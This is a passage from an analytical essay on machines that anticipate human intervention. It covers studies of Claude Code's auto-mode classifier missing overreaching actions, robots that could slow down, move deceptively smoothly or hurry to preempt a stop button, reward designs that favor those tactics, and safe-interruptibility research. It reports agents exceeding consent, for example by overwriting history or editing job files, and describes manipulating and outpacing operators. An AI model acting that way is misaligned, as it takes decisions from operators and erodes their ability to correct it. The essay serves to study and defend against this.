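Real sessions showed a difference in the same direction. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and flagged sessions are not typical.

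Outside researchers have also found that people approve things they shouldn't. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Most of the actions that overstepped the agent's task went ahead because a person had explicitly approved them. Rules that participants wrote in advance did worse than either approving each action or leaving the review to a model. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% still often approved some type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security incidents or concerning practices did so more often than other developers.

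### Consent stretched too far

The August study used clearly dangerous commands. Real agents more often overreach while trying to help, for example by using a password they happen to find. In March, Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 overreaching actions from its employees' real sessions and on 10,000 ordinary actions. The classifier missed 17% of the overreaching actions and blocked 0.4% of the ordinary ones. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

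How useful these rates are depends on how often agents overreach, which the test doesn't measure. If they overreach once in every 1,000 actions, then out of 100,000 actions the classifier would block 83 of the 100 overreaching ones and about 400 ordinary ones. More than four in five blocks would be mistaken. This is tolerable because the agent usually only has to retry after a mistaken block. The same reasoning justifies slowing a robot arm even when the probability of intervention is low.

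In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had approved it. In one case, a user asked Claude to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and Claude tried to overwrite the project's recorded history, which the user hadn't mentioned. In other cases, the classifier treated one earlier approval of something similar as permission for the new action.

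People also assume that consent covers more than it does. Someone who lends a friend a car for the afternoon has not agreed to a trip abroad, but the friend can call and ask. In auto mode, if the classifier wrongly accepts that the user's consent covers a command, the command runs without anyone asking the user.

### Independent tests

Anthropic ran or commissioned these comparisons of its own product, and the results helped it justify a change that also lets customers run its agent for longer. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. He would rather keep agents away from data and tools that can do harm.

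The first independent evaluation was much less favorable. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests in which the permitted targets were right next to forbidden ones, such as jobs with nearly identical names. Auto mode let through 115 of 142 unauthorized actions, or 81%. Of these, 51 were edits to project files, which the classifier doesn't check. When Claude couldn't find the command for cancelling a job or deleting stored data, it sometimes edited the file that recorded the job or data instead.

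Of the actions it did check, the classifier let through 70.3% of the unauthorized ones and blocked 31.9% of the authorized ones. Auto mode raised the share of tasks completed safely only from 29.7% to 32.8%. The researchers stress that their figures aren't comparable with the 17%, because they designed the requests to be hard. Since the test, in April 2026, Anthropic has also given the classifier more information about the project. Still, the test covers the weakness Anthropic had already described, deciding how far a vague request extends.

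A test from October suggests that some misses also occur because the classifier reads a command without seeing what it does. The command "make clean" deletes temporary files in one project and the source code in another, depending on the instructions stored in each. *"Shall We Approve?"* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents an alternative called Caper, which first runs each command in an isolated copy of the project and then has a model decide whether to approve the changes. If the model rejects them, Caper restores the earlier state.

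Several versions were tested on 102 pairs of tasks. Both tasks in a pair had the same request and command, but in one the command also destroyed a file it should have left alone.

| What the approving model saw | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless tasks with a mistaken block |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus a prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
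| The same, plus the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

When the model predicted a command's effects, it prevented at least as much harm as when it observed them, but it still blocked most of the harmless commands. Observing the effects eliminated nearly all of those mistakes. A trial run is therefore better than a prediction when the agent can undo the action. Trial runs don't work for sending an email or buying a train ticket, because nobody can undo the effects on the outside world.

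In a broader set of 682 tasks, Wu and colleagues found harm in 14.8% with auto mode and in 19.7% with no approval step. The gap is hard to interpret because the two agents ran in different software, both used models from companies other than Anthropic, and about 40% of the tasks involved planted instructions, a different problem from misread consent.

### Reflexive clicks and presumed consent

The case for auto mode is that someone who clicks "approve" hundreds of times a day doesn't consider each command, so their approval is no safeguard. Frequent prompts also use up attention needed for the rare dangerous command, and can drive people to switch off checks altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) reviewed 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31, the prompts didn't make the effects clear.

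The case against acting on presumed approval is that the user hasn't actually consented. A user who would have refused isn't helped by the fact that most others would have agreed, and may learn of the action only after the damage. Anthropic itself wrote in March that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for people who review every action carefully, and that it was meant for those who would otherwise skip permissions. Five months later it became the default for both groups, although anyone can switch back, and the company still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

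The strong evidence against reflexive approval makes it hard to defend a prompt for every command, but that doesn't mean a classifier can supply the missing consent. If a user asks an agent to fix a bug, running the project's tests is part of the request, so the agent presumes very little by running them. Before deleting a colleague's job, however, the agent should ask, stating what it will delete and whose it is, because a reflexive click and a classifier's approval are both poor grounds for the deletion.

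Such questions could be rare. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public programming interface are irreversible. At that rate, a task with 500 actions would need about four questions. Users might read that few properly, as they seem to read plans, but none of these studies has tested this. Developers appear to want something similar. When Wu and colleagues asked them what would make them grant an agent more autonomy, more than half of the answers called for clear limits on the agent, visible actions or a way to undo its actions.

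The classifier's typical error also suggests which questions to ask. When it errs, it has usually recognized the danger but misjudged consent, so a designer could use it to flag dangerous actions and ask the user whether they consent. Ji and colleagues similarly propose asking for confirmation of high-risk actions that may be authorized, instead of blocking them. The risk is asking too often. Auto mode's fast filter flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions in March. At that rate, a 500-action task would produce about 43 questions, and many users would probably go back to clicking without reading.

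## When anticipation becomes manipulation or takes control away

The same forecast can help a machine respect an objection or get around it. Suppose the kitchen arm is moving toward the glass jar, and its software calculates a 70% chance that the operator is about to press the stop button. The arm could use that estimate in any of these ways:

- It slows down.
- It keeps its speed and its target but moves more smoothly, so that it looks more careful than it is.
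- It speeds up, so that it finishes before the operator can reach the button.

Slowing down, moving more smoothly and hurrying all make the operator less likely to press the button. Slowing down also makes the jar safer. Smoother motion calms the operator but leaves the jar in the same danger, and hurrying leaves the operator no time to act.

### What counts as manipulation

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, analyze manipulation in terms of four features:

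- Incentive: the behavior increases the reward that the system receives in training.
- Intent: the behavior makes sense as the product of reasoning or planning about how it affects some objective.
- Covertness: the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change their behavior, beliefs or preferences.
- Harm: on one definition, the person would have been better off overall if the system hadn't acted.

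The table shows how these features apply to the arm, assuming that every press lowers the arm's reward in training and that the software compares forecasts before choosing a motion.

| Use of the forecast | Incentive | Intent | Covertness | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slows down | Yes | Yes | Some, if the arm gives no reason | A few lost seconds |
| Moves more smoothly | Yes | Yes | High | The operator drops a justified objection |
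| Hurries | Yes | Yes | Low, since the speed is visible | The jar is in more danger and the operator can't stop the arm |

Incentive and intent are the same in every row, so they can't distinguish a helpful response from a bad one. The smoother motion is the clearest case of manipulation because it works only if the operator doesn't know its purpose. An operator who read on a screen that the arm was moving smoothly to avoid a stop would probably press the button.

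Carroll and colleagues stress that attributing intent to a system implies nothing about whether it has a mind, and doesn't excuse its designers. One test of intent they cite has four conditions: the system had alternatives, it can observe whether the result occurs, its model predicts that the action will cause the result, and the result benefits it. A robot arm meets all four if it picks the smoother motion because its software predicts fewer presses, but not if it always moves smoothly because an engineer liked how that looked.

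*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests other places to look for intent: the designers' aims, the product's purpose, the user's aims, or the foreseeable effects. By the last standard, a company that knew its arm's motion was discouraging justified presses couldn't excuse itself by saying that the software had learned the motion on its own. Similarly, a tribunal refused to let Air Canada blame its chatbot for misinforming a passenger about a discount, as Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Ineliminable Anchor*.

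Covertness is a useful warning sign, but manipulation can also happen in the open. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) gives the example of guilt trips, which often work even when the target recognizes them. A screen that displayed "Stopping now will make your colleagues late" would openly pressure the operator without telling them anything about the jar. True information can also mislead. Carroll and colleagues describe someone who tries to keep you off a plane by telling you about real recent crashes. Similarly, the arm's screen could accurately display "path clear" because nothing blocks the route, although the operator is worried about the jar at the end of it.

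### Taking the decision away

Hurrying is a separate wrong because the arm takes control by making a decision that was the operator's to make, even though it doesn't mislead the operator.

Carroll and colleagues draw a related distinction between persuasion, which a person knows about and agrees to, and coercion, which they know about but don't agree to. Coercion leaves the person's reasoning intact but reduces their acceptable options to one. When the arm hurries, the operator may understand what is happening and have no options at all.

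An agent can take control away openly and with good intentions. Suppose the arm is carrying the jar across a gap between two counters, and its software predicts that the operator will press the button and that a sudden stop would make the jar slip. The arm announces "Setting the jar down first" and speeds up. The prediction about the jar may be correct. But the operator may want the arm to stop because a child has just put a hand on the far counter, and the child's safety matters far more than the jar.

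Regulators sometimes permit a machine to overrule its operator. UN rules, for example, let automated lane keeping suppress a driver's input that would cause a crash. This is easier to defend than a robot arm that speeds up based on its own estimate, because the regulators defined the emergency in advance and drivers can find out about it.

Software agents can also take control away from their users. If an agent predicts that its user will cancel an order for a non-refundable train ticket and therefore buys the ticket sooner, it has taken the decision away from the user, even if it reports the purchase honestly.

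### Why training can reward the wrong response

Designers often want fewer interventions because each one takes effort from the operator. If they reduce an agent's reward each time the operator intervenes, the agent can increase its reward equally well by behaving better or by making interventions less likely in some other way.

Suppose the arm gets a reward of 10 for moving the jar, minus 0.5 for each second it takes and minus 5 if the operator presses the button. The last column adds a penalty of 20 for a broken jar. All the numbers are invented.

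| Motion | Time | Chance of a press | Chance of a broken jar | Average reward | With the penalty for a broken jar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 4 s | 60% | 6% | 5.0 | 3.8 |
| Slower | 6 s | 20% | 2% | 6.0 | 5.6 |
| Smoother, same speed | 4 s | 30% | 10% | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| Faster | 3 s | 10% | 15% | 8.0 | 5.0 |

With no penalty for broken jars, hurrying earns the most reward and the deceptive motion earns the second most. Software that tries different motions and keeps whatever earns more reward can arrive at the deceptive one without anyone intending it.

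Adding the penalty for broken jars makes slowing down the best choice. If the designer also dropped the penalty for presses, hurrying would become the worst option and the deceptive motion the second worst, but moving as before and letting the operator press the button would score slightly better than slowing down. Penalizing the harm is therefore safer than penalizing the press, but it protects against only the harms the designer thought to include. If the operator wants the arm to stop because its motor is waking a baby, a penalty for broken jars gives the arm no reason to stop.

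Carroll and colleagues add that a system's incentive to influence people depends on how easily it can do so and how far ahead it plans. A robot arm has little to gain from changing the operator's trust if it optimizes a single movement, but it could gain a lot if it optimizes a month of work. They describe two remedies: limiting what the system can do to people, and training it as if its actions had no effect on them. Research on interruptions has developed the second remedy furthest.

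### Learning algorithms that ignore interruptions

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) examines how to keep a learning agent from becoming biased against interruptions. In its example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside, which is the more important job. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and brings it in. If the robot's learning treats these shutdowns as part of the task, carrying is worth at most 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay inside, which the people protecting it from the rain did not intend.

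"Safely Interruptible Agents" proposes treating an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behavior rather than an event in its environment. An agent is safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it learns to act as well as it would if nobody were ever going to interrupt it again.

Whether an agent does this depends on how it updates its estimates. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that learn the value of each action in each situation. After an action, they move their estimate toward these targets:

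Q-learning: reward + γ × value of the best next action

Sarsa: reward + γ × value of the next action actually taken

Here γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a move gives no reward itself but brings the arm to a spot where carrying on is worth 10 and stopping is worth 0. The operator stops the arm there half the time, and γ is 0.9. Q-learning values the move at 0.9 × 10, or 9, because it always uses the value of the best next action. Sarsa values it at 0.9 × 5, or 4.5, because it averages over the actions taken, and half of those were stops. If another route is worth 6, Sarsa learns to take it, while Q-learning keeps going to the spot where the operator intervenes.

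Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and ordinary Sarsa is not. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible with a small change that makes its update use an action the agent would have chosen instead of the one the interruption forced on it. The proofs assume a finite environment in which every situation is reachable from every other, learning steps that shrink at a suitable rate, and an agent that tries every action in every situation infinitely often. To allow that exploration, some interruptions must fail at first, although their success rate may rise toward 100%. Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker version of the result for an idealized agent that no real computer could run. They leave open whether policy-search methods, which adjust an agent's behavior directly, are as easy to fix.

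They also assume that the reward is correct. If the reward leaves out the jar, an arm that ignores interruptions will keep heading for the jar however often the operator steps in. It has no reason to avoid the operator, but it doesn't learn from the interventions either. To do that, it needs something else, such as a model like MILE that treats interventions as evidence about what people want.

### Algorithms that adapt to interruptions

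*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) tested such algorithms in small simulated worlds and explained the difference by whether they learn off-policy, meaning that they can learn about one way of behaving while following another. Q-learning does this and Sarsa doesn't. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, show that this explanation is wrong. They extend the usual mathematical model of a learning agent, the Markov decision process, with one more term:

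P(action carried out | the agent's policy, the situation)

The probability that an action is carried out is normally the probability that the agent chooses it. The two differ when an operator can step in or a motor is faulty. Langlois and Everitt call this setting a modified-action Markov decision process. They work out what different algorithms learn in it and run four of them.

| Algorithm | Response to changes in its actions | Left its off switch alone | Avoided damage to its own control |
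|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Ignores them | Yes | No |
| Virtual Sarsa | Ignores them | Yes | No |
| Empirical Sarsa | Adapts to later changes, but not to a change in the current action | No | Yes |
| Evolution strategies | Adapts to all of them | No | Yes |

Virtual Sarsa, like Orseau and Armstrong's fix, updates its estimates with actions drawn from its own policy. It ignores interruptions just as Q-learning does, even though it isn't off-policy. According to Langlois and Everitt, whether an algorithm ignores interruptions depends on the objective it approaches in the long run. Evolution strategies try out whole policies and keep those that earn the most reward, so they favor policies that work around anything that reduces reward, including an operator.

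The last column shows a drawback of ignoring interruptions. In one test, the agent could collect a small reward that made its later actions partly random. The algorithms that left the off switch alone took the reward, because they ignored the randomness as well as the interruptions. Langlois and Everitt point out that a designer can sometimes get an agent to leave the switch alone and avoid the reward by treating the randomness as part of the environment and the interruption as a change to the action.

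These results don't show what a modern robot or software agent would do. The convergence proofs cover algorithms that store a separate value for every situation and action, and try each pair infinitely often. Empirical Sarsa may have no stable solution. The results also concern interruptions that change what the agent does, but if the designer subtracts reward for each press, the penalty becomes part of the task and Q-learning will learn to avoid it.

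An agent that has learned as if nobody will interrupt it has no reason to prepare for an interruption, even one it can predict, so it wouldn't slow down when the operator reaches for the button. Orseau and Armstrong write in their conclusion that an agent that knows about an interruption in advance should finish or secure its work without resisting, and that this "may require a completely different solution". A designer could keep the forecast away from the software that learns the task and give it to a fixed rule that can only slow the arm or ask a question. The arm could then prepare for a press without learning to prevent one.

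### Robots and cars that plan around their influence

*Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) describes a car designed to choose its actions partly for their effect on a nearby driver. Its software modeled that driver as someone who plans to get the most from their own driving. The car worked out its tactics without instructions about signaling. It blocked two lanes to get a driver to move to a third, and it backed up slightly at an intersection to get a driver to go first. A user study suggested that real people responded as intended.

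*Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017) applied a similar idea to an operator steering a robot arm toward one of two bottles. The software estimates how willing the operator is to switch to a plan that the robot demonstrates. If the operator seems willing, the arm moves against their command toward the bottle the software rates as better, because it predicts they will switch. Otherwise, the arm follows their command.

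*Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) summarizes experiments in which teams did better when the person and robot adapted to each other than when only the robot adapted, and people trusted the robot about as much. A robot that always ignored its user scored best by definition, because the researchers had decided which goal was best, but people trusted it less. In a kitchen, the operator may have a good reason to want a different bottle from the one the robot prefers. Mutual adaptation also gives the least influence to the people who are most willing to compromise.

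*A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) examines how long such influence lasts. It defines influence as robot behavior that changes what a person does in a way that improves the robot's performance. Within 12 interactions, people learned to disregard robots that used existing methods, which assume that a person always responds in the same way. In a simulation, drivers became more aggressive if a car had cut in front of them in more than three of the last six encounters. A car using an existing method then had more collisions than one whose software allowed for the change.

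In one of their experiments, 11 people walked back and forth across a room to build a tower of blocks while a drone crossed their path. The drone's software used this objective:

value of an action = task reward + λ × the person's uncertainty about the drone's aims

The task reward favored speed and penalized collisions, and λ set how much the uncertainty counted. The drone switched at random between yielding early and late. Over 25 crossings, it spent less time backing away than a drone that always yielded at the same distance, so people gave way to it more. The result suggests that a robot can gain from being hard to predict, though the participants were mostly young men at one university.

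By the standards of Carroll and colleagues, the drone comes close to manipulation. It had an incentive, its software planned for the effect, and its behavior obscured its aims. The harm was a short wait, and the people shared a room with the drone but weren't supervising it. The same objective would be much worse in a machine with an operator, who needs to know what the machine is trying to do in order to judge when to stop it.

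*Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that influences a person to learn what they want. Someone making pancakes and someone making muffins both start by mixing batter, so watching them mix reveals little. Ghose and colleagues look for critical decision points, where people with different goals would do different things next. Suppose that, once the batter is mixed, 90% of pancake makers would reach for the pan, but only 10% of muffin makers would. If the two goals were equally likely beforehand, seeing the person reach for the pan raises the probability of pancakes from 50% to 90%. The robot plans its actions to reach these points sooner while still making progress on the meal.

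In simulation and on real robots, this method revealed people's goals earlier and more accurately than the other methods tested. The robot needs to ask fewer questions, which helps people who are busy or find it hard to speak. But the method assumes that a person's goal stays the same during the task. If the robot puts a pan within reach, someone with no strong preference may make pancakes because the pan is there, and the robot will count this as a correct prediction.

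Ghose and colleagues also tested the method in hide-and-seek, where the robot used it to catch the human player sooner. A method that finds out what someone wants can therefore be used to help them or to work against them.

### The case for influence

The strongest argument for planning around influence is that machines influence people anyway. A driver who edges into a lane causes others to slow down, and an autonomous car will do the same whether or not its software models the effect. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, a later article on the approach of Sadigh and colleagues, argues that cars treating other drivers as moving obstacles are physically safe but defensive and hard to understand. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* presents influence as a way to steer drivers toward safer outcomes. If a car can prevent a crash by getting a driver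 to slow down, the driver benefits too.

Carroll and colleagues also argue that intentional influence isn't always manipulation. Software that chooses math exercises is supposed to change what students believe, and would be useless if it didn't. People can also ask to be influenced, as when someone wants a recommender system to get them to study more.

But someone has to judge whether a benefit is shared, and in most of these systems the designer does so alone. The student knows the exercises are meant to teach math, but the driver who moves to the third lane didn't agree to anything and may never learn why the other car blocked the way. Drivers tolerate some of this from strangers, since they lose little and can still refuse to move.

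Influencing an operator is harder to justify than influencing another driver, because the operator's job is to catch the machine's mistakes. A driver who gives way to a car loses a few seconds, but an operator who stops checking a robot removes the protection against its mistakes, including mistakes about what is good for the operator. A robot arm can still influence its operator legitimately by showing its planned path or proving that it handles glass well. This gives the operator better grounds for a decision, and may lead them to intervene more often or less.

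### Overrides that never happen

Even an honest and helpful accommodation destroys evidence of whether the forecast behind it was right. Suppose the arm slows down 100 times because it predicts a press, and the operator presses the button anyway in five of those cases. If the operator would also have pressed in those five cases without the slowdown, the forecast was right at least five times. In each of the other 95 cases, the slower speed may have satisfied an operator who would otherwise have pressed, or the operator may not have been about to press at all. The log is compatible with an accuracy of anywhere from 5% to 100%.

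Li and colleagues prove a general result of this kind about whether a system has drifted from its goal. If two runs leave identical records but the system drifted in only one of them, no monitor that reads only the record can be right about both, and adding more such monitors doesn't help. By analogy, the arm's log is the same whether the operator was satisfied or never meant to press, so telling these cases apart requires information from outside the log.

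### Skills that operators stop using

Operators also lose practice. Suppose an operator used to intervene 50 times a month and the arm now anticipates 40 of those interventions. The operator gets a fifth of the practice, and the ten remaining cases are harder, since the ones the software failed to predict are probably less typical.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) make a broader version of this argument about software agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They start from what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983: the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it matters most. Mitchell and colleagues argue that long use of agents weakens the attention, judgment and knowledge of the task that people need to oversee them. People who only approve an agent's work get less practice at doing it, and newcomers may never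 learn it.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. A tired overseer approves quickly, the developer treats the approval as a sign of success, and training then favors confident summaries and easily skimmed plans, which make another quick approval more likely. Counting the absence of an override as success could create the same loop in a robot. They also warn that an agent able to predict what its overseer won't inspect could use those predictions to hide problems.

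Mitchell and colleagues' position paper draws much of its evidence from related settings, such as essay writing with language models, and from developers' own reports of losing concentration. It doesn't test operators whose machines adjust before they intervene. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person has to follow and authorize as they happen. This difference is real, but it doesn't show how much skill people will lose. The case for regular practice doesn't depend on the exact amount, since practice is a small burden compared with having an operator who can't take over.

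### Announcing and recording an early response

The simplest remedy is a message such as "Slowed down because your hand moved toward the button", which lets the operator correct a wrong guess. Announcing every small change would bring back the fatigue that makes people approve permission prompts without reading them, so minor slowdowns could go into a summary that the operator reads later. The agent should announce a change of route or a purchase early enough for the operator to object.

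Announcements make influence less covert, but knowing about an influence doesn't always protect people from it. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) cite earlier research in which people recognized a manipulative website design and still fell for it. They also tested 16 types of manipulative design on people, on agents that operate websites, and on agents with a human supervisor. Supervision helped agents avoid more of these designs, but supervisors' attention narrowed and their mental load grew. An operator who is already watching an arm closely may have little attention left for messages about it.

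The machine should record each early slowdown separately, along with the forecast behind it, the action the machine would otherwise have taken, and what the operator did next. These records can't establish whether the operator was about to intervene, so the machine could sometimes ask afterward, "Were you about to stop the arm?" Operators may misremember, and some will give the answer they think the designer wants, but their answers are still evidence from outside the log.

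Logs have their own risks, because a record of where an operator looked and how often they hesitated is also a record of their performance at work. Mitchell and colleagues raise this concern about their own proposals for monitoring overseers, such as checking whether people spend less time on each review while approving just as much. If employers judge operators by these measures, operators will learn to score well on them.

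### Sometimes withholding the response

A more reliable way to test the forecast is to ignore it at random in a small share of cases and see whether the operator presses the button. If the arm doesn't slow down in 20 tests and the operator presses the button in 14 of them, the forecast was right 70% of the time, although the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%. With 140 presses in 200 tests, that range narrows to 63% to 76%.

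Operators sometimes run this test themselves. Herrmann describes a plant operator who is warned that a pump will fail, keeps a spare ready, and deliberately ignores the warning to find out how reliable the prediction is. This is sensible because she has the spare, and a designer needs a similar safeguard before withholding an accommodation. The arm could withhold one when handling a plastic jar in the middle of a table, but not a glass jar at the edge.

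That restriction limits what the test can show. People intervene less readily over plastic than over glass, so a predictor that does well in the safe cases may do badly in the dangerous ones. The operator should also agree to the tests in advance. Otherwise, the designer would be secretly experimenting on the person who is supposed to be in charge.

Withholding the response also gives operators back some of their practice. To maintain their skills, Mitchell and colleagues further suggest regular sessions of working without the AI system, and having the organization plant harmless errors to check whether overseers still notice them. An operator who misses several may need a break or more training. The arm's operators could practice for an hour a week with early accommodation switched off, in a kitchen with no glass.

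### An override that works in time

The stop button should work whatever the predictor estimates, because an overconfident machine in the off-switch game has too little incentive to wait for its operator. Even a button that always works doesn't help if the arm finishes before the operator can press it. Designers can prevent this by requiring that a predicted intervention never makes the machine take an irreversible step sooner. They can test this by running the machine with and without the predictor and comparing how long the operator has to act. If the arm normally reaches the jar in three seconds, it may take four when the predictor forecasts a press, but never two. The same rule would stop a software agent from buying a ticket sooner because its user seemed likely to cancel.

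Operators also need a way to undo an accommodation. Herrmann wants interfaces for intervention that let people start, finish and sometimes reverse a change quickly. If the arm swings wide for no good reason, the operator should be able to send it back to its original path as easily as they can stop it.

Neither of these protects against the smoother motion, because an operator who sees no danger won't press a working button. Developers have to solve that problem by not rewarding a low number of presses in training, and by testing whether people still notice real danger when the machine moves smoothly.

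### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act makes some of these remedies legal duties by requiring that people be able to override and stop high-risk systems. According to Li and colleagues, the oversight measures must fit the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. Mitchell and colleagues add that overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong.

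These duties don't forbid a machine from slowing down because it expects a button press. A high-risk system that hurried to finish before its overseer could react would be hard to reconcile with them, since a person can't intervene in something that is already over. Reassuring behavior that hides a real danger would also undermine the overseer's ability to notice anomalies. The article is less useful for preventing overseers from getting out of practice. It requires that they be able to step in, but as Mitchell and colleagues complain, governance rules do little to address whether people can realistically do what is required of them.

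Many of the machines discussed here fall outside the article. A kitchen arm or an agent that books train tickets wouldn't usually count as high-risk, and cars come mainly under separate vehicle rules. As adopted in 2024, the Act scheduled these duties to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems and in August 2027 for AI that is part of a regulated product such as machinery. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, so a designer would need to check which date now applies to their product.
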